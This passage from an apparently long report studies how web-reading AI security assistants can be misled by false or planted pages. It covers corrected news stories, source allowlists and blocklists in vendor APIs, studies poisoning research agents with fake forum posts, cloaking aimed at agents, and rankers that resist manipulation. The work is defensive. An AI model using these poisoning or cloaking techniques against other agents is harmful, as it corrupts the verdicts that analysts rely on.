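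The address was weak evidence. The government had cautioned in its report that some traffic from the listed addresses might be legitimate. The Post's follow-up, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, reported that at least 30% of the addresses belonged to shared services, including servers run by Yahoo and Amazon. Investigators found a criminal toolkit called Neutrino on the laptop, but it had no apparent connection to the Russian operation.

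According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the Post rewrote its headline and parts of the article almost an hour after the utility's statement, without telling readers. More than half a day later, it added an editor's note at the bottom withdrawing the claim about the grid. The article still linked the laptop's malware to the Russian operation, as the Vermont newspaper Seven Days (2017) observed. A follow-up corrected that claim three days after the original story.

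Even the Snopes fact-check still contains an error. It lists as true that the malware was "reportedly similar or identical" to the Russians', but further down it quotes the Post's finding that the two appeared to be unconnected. An assistant that used only the summary at the top would repeat a claim that the rest of the page contradicts.

Other news sites had copied the story by then, and only some of them added the correction. The Jerusalem Post's *Russian hackers penetrated Vermont electric utility* was still online without a correction in November 2024, although it did mention that Reuters couldn't confirm the report. *Russians hacked into US power grid* (2016), on the Philippine news site Rappler, still had its original headline in May 2026, with the Washington Post's correction added as the last paragraph. The Philadelphia Inquirer published both the follow-up and an early version of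 the story, *Russian hack of Vermont utility shows risk to power grid, officials say*, which was still uncorrected in July 2024. A score for the whole website can't help an assistant choose between those two pages.

### Three revised or withdrawn claims

A week before the Burlington story, the security company CrowdStrike published a report on malware in a smartphone app that Ukrainian soldiers used to aim artillery. The company attributed the malware to Fancy Bear, the Russian group it also blamed for hacking the Democratic National Committee, and said that Ukraine had lost 80% of its D-30 howitzers. One of the company's founders presented the report as further evidence that Russia had hacked the committee.

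Sources close to the Ukrainian military and the app's creator questioned the finding within days, according to VOA's *Skeptics Doubt Ukraine Hack, Its Link to DNC Cyberattack*. In March 2017, VOA reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, objected to how CrowdStrike had used its data. CrowdStrike revised the report on March 23, three months after publication, and lowered its estimate of the losses to between 15% and 20%.

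The revised page for CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016) is one of the better corrections because it has the new figure in a note at the top. But the note doesn't withdraw the attribution to Fancy Bear. A critical blog, emptywheel (2017), called the report speculative but still called it quite likely that Russia had planted the malware. An assistant that read "CrowdStrike revised its report" would be wrong to conclude that the whole report was false.

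Retellings had also dropped some of the report's caution. CrowdStrike wrote that the malware "may have facilitated reconnaissance", but DW's *Reports links Kremlin to hacking of Ukraine, US* said that units using the app had given away their positions. A correction on CrowdStrike's own page would not have changed DW's article.

The toothbrush story had less evidence behind it. On January 30, 2024, the Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung reported that criminals had used three million infected electric toothbrushes to knock a company's website offline for four hours. According to SecurityWeek, the article stressed that the attack "actually happened" and implied that the information came from the security company Fortinet. Cluley noted in *Tooth be told* that hundreds of media outlets repeated the claim. They all relied on one interview, so the repetition was not further evidence that the attack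 had happened.

About a week later, after security specialists had pointed out the lack of evidence, Fortinet said that the toothbrushes were only an illustration and that the story had been distorted in translation. The newspaper disagreed. Its journalist said, according to TechRadar, that Fortinet had given details of the damage and had not objected to the text when it received it before publication. The attack didn't happen, but the two sides still dispute who caused the error.

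Some websites that had spread the story corrected it openly. Notebookcheck put Fortinet's statement above its original article. Tom's Hardware's *Security firm now says toothbrush DDOS attack didn't happen* (2024) has a new headline and two updates, but the page's address still contains the old claim. An assistant choosing pages from a list of titles and addresses would see the contradiction and have to open the page to resolve it.

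The withdrawn paper on ransomware looked more authoritative than either story. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two at Safe Security, a security company. In September 2025, five months after the paper's date, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) still presented the exact figure, 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents, as a finding from real-world data. Rosenquist (2025) repeated the claim on a blog and linked to the paper.

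The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then publicly criticized the paper. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he argued that companies that respond to ransomware attacks find stolen passwords and unpatched devices behind them. Others complained that the paper didn't explain how its authors had determined that an attack involved AI. According to Techzine, MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

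Removing the paper stopped new readers from finding it there, but left the articles that cite it without a visible correction. Readers who find the file missing may assume it has moved, and a new title doesn't tell them that the old one was wrong. More encouragingly, Techzine reports that Google's AI Overview told users there was no evidence for the percentage. Techzine doesn't say whether this was before or after the critics published their objections, so the system could have been summarizing them.

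### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards made by Supermicro, a California company, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied the story and called for a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cybersecurity agency also cast doubt on it, according to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018).

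Bloomberg stood by its reporting and cited 17 sources, but Klein reported a month later that some of the main allegations each came from a single anonymous source. The total of 17 therefore overstates the support for those allegations.

In December 2018, a third-party audit of old and new Supermicro boards found no malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). The audit couldn't rule out malicious chips in boards it didn't cover. Bloomberg published a longer story about Supermicro in February 2021, but Daring Fireball's *Bloomberg, at Long Last, Follows up on ‘The Big Hack’* (2021) noted that it offered no new evidence about Apple or Amazon and that Bloomberg hadn't retracted the original claims. Supermicro (2021) rejected the new story too and quoted the National Security Agency as saying it couldn't confirm the incident.

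The companies had an obvious interest in denying the story, and the agencies might have had secrets to keep. But a single altered board would have largely settled the question, and by 2021 nobody had publicly produced one. The claim about Apple and Amazon is therefore probably false, though nobody has disproved it. A security assistant should report it as disputed and shouldn't treat a server as suspicious just because Supermicro made it.

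Bloomberg published the denials in full on a separate page, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack*, which is now for subscribers only. An assistant without a subscription couldn't read the complete statements there, though it might find accounts of the denials on other sites.

### Finding the claim without the correction

The delays and the state of the pages vary a good deal between cases:

| Claim | Kind | Time until correction or exposure | Where a reader can find the correction |
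|---|---|---|---|
| Russians penetrated the grid in Vermont | Error | Hours for the grid, three days for the malware | On the Post's page and some copies |
| Ukraine lost 80% of its howitzers | Error | Three months | At the top of the original page |
| Toothbrushes attacked a Swiss company | Error, with a dispute over its cause | About a week | On some of the sites that repeated the story |
| AI was behind 80% of ransomware | Error | Over five months | In news reports about the withdrawal |
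| A GitHub tool only downloads debugging data | Deception | About 11 months | In Google's warning |
| Apple and Amazon found spy chips | Dispute | No retraction | In the denials |

An assistant that reads several pages about one of the famous claims will often find the correction. Suppose a search on the Burlington incident returns ten pages, six of them without the correction, and the assistant picks pages at random. If it reads one page, it has a 60% chance of missing the correction. If it reads three, the chance falls to 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or about 17%. Real search rankings aren't random, and a query that repeats the false headline may favor the uncorrected copies.

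An assistant can find the right page and still miss the correction. Rappler's correction is at the end of the article, and some of the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested cut long pages short. The assistant could also believe a withdrawn claim because several sites repeat it. The Jerusalem Post and the Philippine site both cite The Washington Post, so once The Washington Post has withdrawn a claim, their reports add no evidence for it. To notice this, the assistant has to trace the claim back to its first publisher and check whether that publisher still stands by it.

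Tracing a claim to its source works well against honest errors but poorly against a planted page, because the page's author still stands by the claim. If security researchers later expose the author, their warning will probably appear on another website, as Google's did, and the planted page may remain unchanged.

A correction also comes too late for an alert that the assistant has already closed. If the assistant cleared a domain because of a false report published that day, and the correction took as long as CrowdStrike's, an intruder could have had three months in the network. A security team could limit the damage by saving the address and text of every web page the assistant relied on for a verdict, checking those pages again for a few months, and reopening the alert if one of them changes or disappears. These checks would have caught the Post's unannounced edits and the removal of the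 ransomware paper. For the GitHub tool, the team would also have had to repeat the search, because the warning appeared on a page that didn't exist at the time of the first search.

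## Restricting the sources an assistant may search and cite

Saving and rechecking web pages helps a security team find wrong verdicts after the fact. The team can also limit which sources the assistant uses by switching off web search, excluding certain sites with a blocklist, or using an allowlist of the only sources it may search or cite. Researchers have tested such limits on general research agents, but nobody seems to have published a test on a security assistant.

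### Where each control acts

| Control | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switching web search off | Stops all web searches | A planted claim arrives through a threat intelligence database |
| Blocklist | Keeps named sites out of the search results | The planted page is on a site that nobody has listed |
| Allowlist | Keeps all other sites out of the search results | An approved site carries false text |
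| Limit on reading | Removes some retrieved pages before the model reads them | The false page passes the filter |
| Limit on citations | Restricts which sources the answer may cite | The model relies on a page that it doesn't cite |

In the formula for a changed verdict, switching search off makes the first factor zero, while blocklists, allowlists and the limit on reading reduce exposure. A blocklist does little against front-running, because the attacker can publish on an unknown site. An allowlist excludes that site, but it also excludes every legitimate site that nobody has approved.

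Limiting which sources an assistant may cite doesn't make it less likely to read or accept planted claims, and it could make those claims harder to spot. Suppose the model reads a planted blog, accepts that a domain is harmless, and may cite only large security companies. It might then support the claim with a link to a company's general article about software updates. An analyst could miss the mismatch because such mismatches are common. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences that AI search engines wrote. The team therefore needs a record of everything the model read. OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for developers, can return every address the model consulted as well as the shorter list it cited.

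### What current products allow

Microsoft Security Copilot offers few options between full web access and none, because "Public web" is the only website plugin Microsoft lists. Its administrators, called owners, can restrict preinstalled plugins to themselves, and the change takes effect immediately for everyone else. Microsoft's instructions for owners don't include a way to approve individual sites.

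Agents need to be checked separately, because setting up a Security Copilot agent automatically turns on the plugins it requires, even if the owner has restricted those plugins for staff. If an agent required the public web plugin, it might still be able to search the web after the owner had blocked analysts from doing so.

A team that builds its own agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, has finer control. The agent can search the web through Bing in three ways: specific addresses, open search and custom search. For a custom search, the builder lists approved pages on an "Active" tab and excluded pages on a "Blocked" tab, as in the car dealer example in Microsoft's *Optimize prompts using Bing Custom Search*. An agent could search a security company's research blog but skip an outdated section. Because builders can combine the three options, a carefully chosen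 list protects little if open search is also on. Administrators can turn Bing search off altogether.

Small differences in an address can change what the agent searches. If a builder enters fabrikam.com as a source, Microsoft also includes news.fabrikam.com, but not if the builder enters www.fabrikam.com. Microsoft warns that using forums or social networks as sources can lead to nonsensical or irrelevant answers.

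According to Microsoft's *Use public websites to improve generative answers*, Copilot Studio also checks the results for proper citations and relevance, though it relaxes the citation requirement if the builder allows ungrounded responses. These checks may catch an unsourced claim, but an answer that accurately repeats a false page would presumably pass.

In OpenAI's Responses API, a developer can allow or block up to 100 domains, and each entry includes its subdomains. In a separate interface for agents, described in OpenAI's *Web search*, search stays off unless the developer adds the tool, even if a prompt asks for a search. Developers can also keep the agent away from live sites by restricting it to saved web content, but the saved copies may already include a page that an attacker published weeks before the attack.

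Anthropic lets developers use either an allowlist or a blocklist in a request, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, entries for the web search tool can include a path, such as example.com/blog, but the tool that opens pages compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. This difference could easily cause mistakes. For example, a blocklist entry for example.com/forum would keep the forum out of the search results but wouldn't stop the model from opening a forum page whose address it already had.

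Web search is on by default in Anthropic's ready-made toolset for agents, so teams that don't want it have to switch it off. Newer versions of the search tool can have the model write code to filter results before reading them. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes this as a way to remove irrelevant material and reduce text processing. This filtering probably wouldn't remove a planted page about the domain in a security alert, because the page would be highly relevant.

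Teams should test whether a filter works as documented. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is weak evidence of a fault, because someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem and it didn't recur in the user's two or three later runs. A team can check its filter by asking the assistant about a page on an excluded site and inspecting the full list of sources.

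Vendors can also withdraw a control. Microsoft removed a website blocklist from Microsoft 365 Copilot, its general office assistant, within days of introducing it, according to Petri's *Microsoft Rolls Back Domain Exclusion for Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Some administrators had wanted an allowlist instead.

### Blocking user-generated content in a test

Zhang and colleagues tested a blocklist on Co-STORM, one of the three research agents they had attacked with false forum posts. The blocklist covered Reddit, Wikipedia, YouTube and five other platforms. Zhang's team ran all 176 questions with and without it and had a language model score the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth.

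| Average per question | No blocking | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| User-generated pages retrieved | 2.1 | 0 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score | 4.30 | 4.26 |

They didn't repeat the attack with the blocklist on, and didn't need to, because an agent that never retrieves pages from these platforms can't read a false post there. The blocklist would have prevented the mentions of invented products that appeared in about 31% of Co-STORM's reports, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading false posts on other sites.

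Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but the quality score fell by only 0.04. They explain that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes, so it may not capture the loss of first-hand experience. The score also doesn't measure whether the reports are correct. Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the missing pages, which suggests that the effect could be larger for an agent that reads fewer pages.

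The result is a poor guide to how much useful information blocking sources would remove in security work. Many sources can answer a question about the best brunch in town, but a forum thread may be the only public explanation of why an antivirus product flags a particular file.

### What an allowlist could cost

An average quality score can barely reflect a serious loss on the few questions that depend on small sources. For example, a team might investigate 200 new indicators in a month and find useful web coverage of 30. If small blogs off the allowlist are the only sources for 12 of those 30, the allowlist removes 40% of the useful coverage. Those 12 are only 6% of all the indicators investigated, so a score averaged over every investigation would barely change.

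The harm depends on whether the missing reports covered malicious or harmless indicators. Suppose nine of the 12 blogs each correctly identified a malicious indicator and the other three each correctly identified a harmless one. Without the blogs, an assistant that sends unknown indicators to an analyst creates up to 12 more reviews, or four hours of work at 20 minutes each. An assistant that closes alerts about unknown indicators could miss nine attacks. An allowlist is therefore much safer when the assistant sends unknown indicators for review than when it closes the alerts.

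Adding the 12 blogs to the list afterwards may not help much, because other blogs may be the first to report next month's indicators. The large vendors aren't a full substitute, since two leading ones had so few indicators in common. A team also can't approve every security blog, because the list is limited to 100 domains.

These losses must be weighed against the planted pages the allowlist keeps out, and nobody knows how many there are. If attackers had planted pages about three of the 200 indicators, the allowlist would block those on new websites but not those on an approved site.

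### Untrusted text on trusted sites

Users write much of the text on some well-known sites. Zhang and colleagues note that a single editor created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia over more than a decade before people discovered them in 2022. On a code host such as GitHub, an allowlist entry for the whole domain admits a security company's projects along with those of anyone who opens an account. Some hosting platforms give each customer a subdomain, so an entry that automatically includes subdomains admits every customer's website.

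Uploaded files cause a similar problem on sites whose own pages are reliable. Scammers uploaded a PDF with false contact details to a University of Michigan file-sharing site, and an allowlist that covered the university's whole domain would have included it. If the product supports it, the team can approve just the research group's pages, though this helps only if outsiders can't upload files there.

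Hijacked sites are harder to exclude because the attacker can alter pages that the owner normally writes. Luo and colleagues point out that research agents send web requests with recognizable features. The attacker could use those features for cloaking, which means showing the altered page only to the agents, and an analyst who followed the assistant's link would then find nothing wrong.

An approved site can also change owners. If a small security company closes and doesn't renew its domain, an attacker can register the name and publish under it. The allowlist would still accept the site because it checks only the domain name. A recent registration date might reveal the change, but an attacker who bought the domain before it expired would keep the old date. Teams can reduce this risk by removing sites they no longer use and periodically checking who runs the rest.

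Blocking new domains doesn't solve these problems, because attackers can also add false content to old sites. A rule that rejects domains registered within the past year would still allow a false reply posted today in a ten-year-old forum thread. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 23 assumed an attacker who publishes new pages, and only three considered one who edits existing pages.

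The date of the text itself would be more useful, but an assistant may not have it. Anthropic's search results include the date a page was last updated, but not whether someone added a false reply or corrected a spelling mistake. For a common administration tool, the assistant could compare the current page with a copy from a year earlier and treat newer text with more caution. A domain registered last week would have no earlier text to compare.

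### Filters for pages that get through

A filter might still detect a planted page that gets past the list. Zhang and colleagues tested one common method, perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text's words. Some automatically generated attack texts are garbled and have high perplexity. But when the researchers compared 300 altered snippets with 300 genuine ones, the altered snippets had lower perplexity on average because they were more fluent. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore have tended to remove the genuine snippets.

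Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. Given one altered and one genuine snippet, the best of three related measures would pick out the altered one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing the filter would also remove many genuine posts that are well written.

Another option is to have a language model judge each page. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They didn't test how accurate the judgments would be. A dedicated classifier would need less computation per page, but there is no suitable labeled dataset to train it on, and attackers could change their writing to avoid it.

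They also tested whether a finished report looks suspicious next to one written without the false text. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, altered and unaltered Co-STORM reports on the same question averaged 0.86, while unaltered reports on different wordings of a question averaged 0.72. The altered reports therefore didn't stand out, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Two unaltered runs of the same question would have been a better baseline.

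Comparing the assistant's outputs with and without web search may work better in triage, where a successful planted page changes the whole verdict and a team could spot the difference.

### A two-stage defence against optimized pages

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, a two-stage method that a search provider could use to reduce the influence of pages rewritten to attract AI citations. The first stage changes which pages the model reads, and the second changes how the model uses them.

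The first stage adjusts an existing reranker, a program that sorts the retrieved pages before the model gets the best five. The researchers trained the adjustment on examples containing an original page, a rewritten version of it and another relevant page. The adjusted reranker should put both of the other pages above the rewritten one. The change for page d and question q is:

r(q, d) = log[P_adjusted(d | q) / P_original(d | q)]

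Each P is the page's share of the ranking probability among all the candidates. If a rewritten page's share falls from 40% to 10%, r is log(0.25), or about −1.39, so the page moves down. Training lowers r for the rewritten page relative to the two ordinary ones. It also keeps r similar for the ordinary pages, so that the defence doesn't promote one over the other.

The second stage adds written notes to the answering model's instructions. Another model writes the notes by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that either used it or ignored too many good pages. The notes describe warning signs and exceptions, such as honest pages that share some of those signs. The answering model needs no retraining.

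The researchers tested GEO Defender on 616 cases with five models. In each case, one of ten pages had been rewritten using one of seven methods, four of which weren't used to train the defence. On average, the models used the rewritten page as a source in 50.3% of answers without the defence and 6.2% with it. With the defence, they used the other pages 94.1% as much as when no page had been rewritten, compared with 87.8% without the defence.

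For GPT-5.5, Li and colleagues also tested the two stages separately:

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page (%) | Use of other pages (% of the clean level) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 89.7 |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4 | 71.7 |
| Adjusted reranker only | 10.1 | 98.8 |
| Written notes only | 10.4 | 78.0 |
| Both stages | 5.0 | 86.7 |

The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 use fewer pages of every kind, a drawback that caution prompts also had in some of the earlier experiments. The reranker alone accounted for most of the reduction in attacks and preserved nearly all the use of other pages. Adding the notes halved the remaining attacks but reduced that use by about 12 points, which could outweigh the benefit where good sources are scarce.

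GEO Defender doesn't show that a model can reject a false verdict, because the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. An attack counted as successful if the model used an optimized page, even if every statement on it was true. In security work, the same defence might lower the rank of an accurate report because its publisher had optimized it. The defence also needs better pages to rank above the optimized one. Each test case had nine such pages, but for a new domain, the planted page may be the only result, so lowering its rank would have no effect.

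All seven rewriting methods also predate the defence, so none was designed to get around it. The reranker mainly helps search providers and teams that run their own search system, since customers of a closed assistant usually can't change how it ranks pages.

### Letting web text raise suspicion but not clear an indicator

A team can keep small blogs in the search results and still limit the harm from planted pages by using an asymmetric rule. Under this rule, a web page can make the assistant more suspicious of an indicator, but can't clear it without internal evidence or independent corroboration. AuthRank gives less weight to any page by an unknown author, even one that warns of a malicious domain, whereas this rule keeps the warning. Of the 12 blogs in the example, the nine that reported malicious indicators would still count, and only the three that reported harmless ones would need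 other support.

The assistant treats any likelihood ratio that favors benign as 1, so a page that would have doubled the odds that a domain is benign leaves them unchanged. This discards some good evidence so that attackers gain nothing by publishing more convincing reassurance.

The rule depends on what counts as support. A second website isn't enough. Luo and colleagues proposed provenance tagging as a defence for research agents and found that it preserved the quality of the reports, but an attacker could bypass it by spreading false material over several sites. Better support would be the company's own software inventory, or a hash that matches a file obtained directly from a known manufacturer. A manufacturer's official list of its update servers could also count if the team already knows that the site belongs to the manufacturer. An allowlist could be useful for naming the sites that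 may help clear an indicator, while still letting the assistant read other sites.

Internal evidence isn't always enough either, because a planted cover story can change how the assistant interprets the logs. To avoid this, the assistant could reach one verdict from internal evidence alone, then search the web and reach a second. Ordinary software could keep the more suspicious verdict unless new evidence outside the web page author's control supported the less suspicious one. This would be more reliable than a verification prompt, because the model couldn't override the software. However, nobody seems to have tested this approach on a security assistant.

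The rule would create more work for analysts. Suppose that in 1,000 alerts about unfamiliar domains, the assistant would close 200 because of a reassuring web page, and that five of those pages are planted. With the rule, internal records confirm 150 of the 195 alerts with genuine pages, and an analyst reviews the other 45 and the five attacks. At 15 minutes each, the 50 reviews take 12.5 hours, or 2.5 hours for each attack the analyst has a chance to catch. But if only one page in 10,000 alerts were planted, the team would spend over 110 hours on reviews for a chance to catch one attack. A team might therefore apply the rule first to computers where a missed attack would do the most damage.

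The rule doesn't prevent false accusations and might encourage them. An attacker could publish reports that 40 harmless domains spread malware, and if analysts spent half an hour investigating each one, the team would lose 20 hours. The attacker could also try to get a rival's website or an important supplier blocked, so an unsupported warning should only move an alert up the queue. If the team limited the time analysts spend on such warnings, an attacker might try to use up that time before a real attack.

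The rule doesn't prevent false attribution either, because blaming a rival group leaves the verdict at "malicious". The team would need a separate rule that the assistant reports attribution found on the web as a named source's claim and doesn't narrow the investigation because of it. The team would then keep looking for other groups' tools, which would lengthen the search when the published attribution was right.
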